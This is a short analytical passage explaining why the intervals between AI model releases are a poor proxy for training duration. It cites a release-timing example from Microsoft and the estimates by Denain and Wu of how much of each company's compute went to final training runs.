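When training durations are not published, the time between a company's releases is not a reliable substitute. Microsoft described MAI-Base-1 in June 2026 and announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15, about four months later, but MAI-Base-2 took only 38 days to pretrain. The K2-Horizon team released six models together, so the time between those releases was zero.

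Much of the time between releases goes to experiments and other work before the final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% |

These shares do not show how long training took either. If prices and chips were the same for all work, 9.6% of a year's spending would pay for 35 days on every chip the company used, or 140 days on a quarter of them. OpenAI's share also covers several models, whose training may have overlapped.

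Releases also lag behind training, so Denain and Wu matched each company's compute spending to models released one quarter later.

The gap between releases can be shorter or longer than the training run. A company can start pretraining its next model before it releases the current one, so a 200-day run could end only 100 days after the previous release. It can also release several reasoning models from one base model, each after a few more weeks of reinforcement learning. Releases can therefore be frequent even as pretraining runs get longer, and a long gap may only mean that the developer spent more time on experiments and testing.
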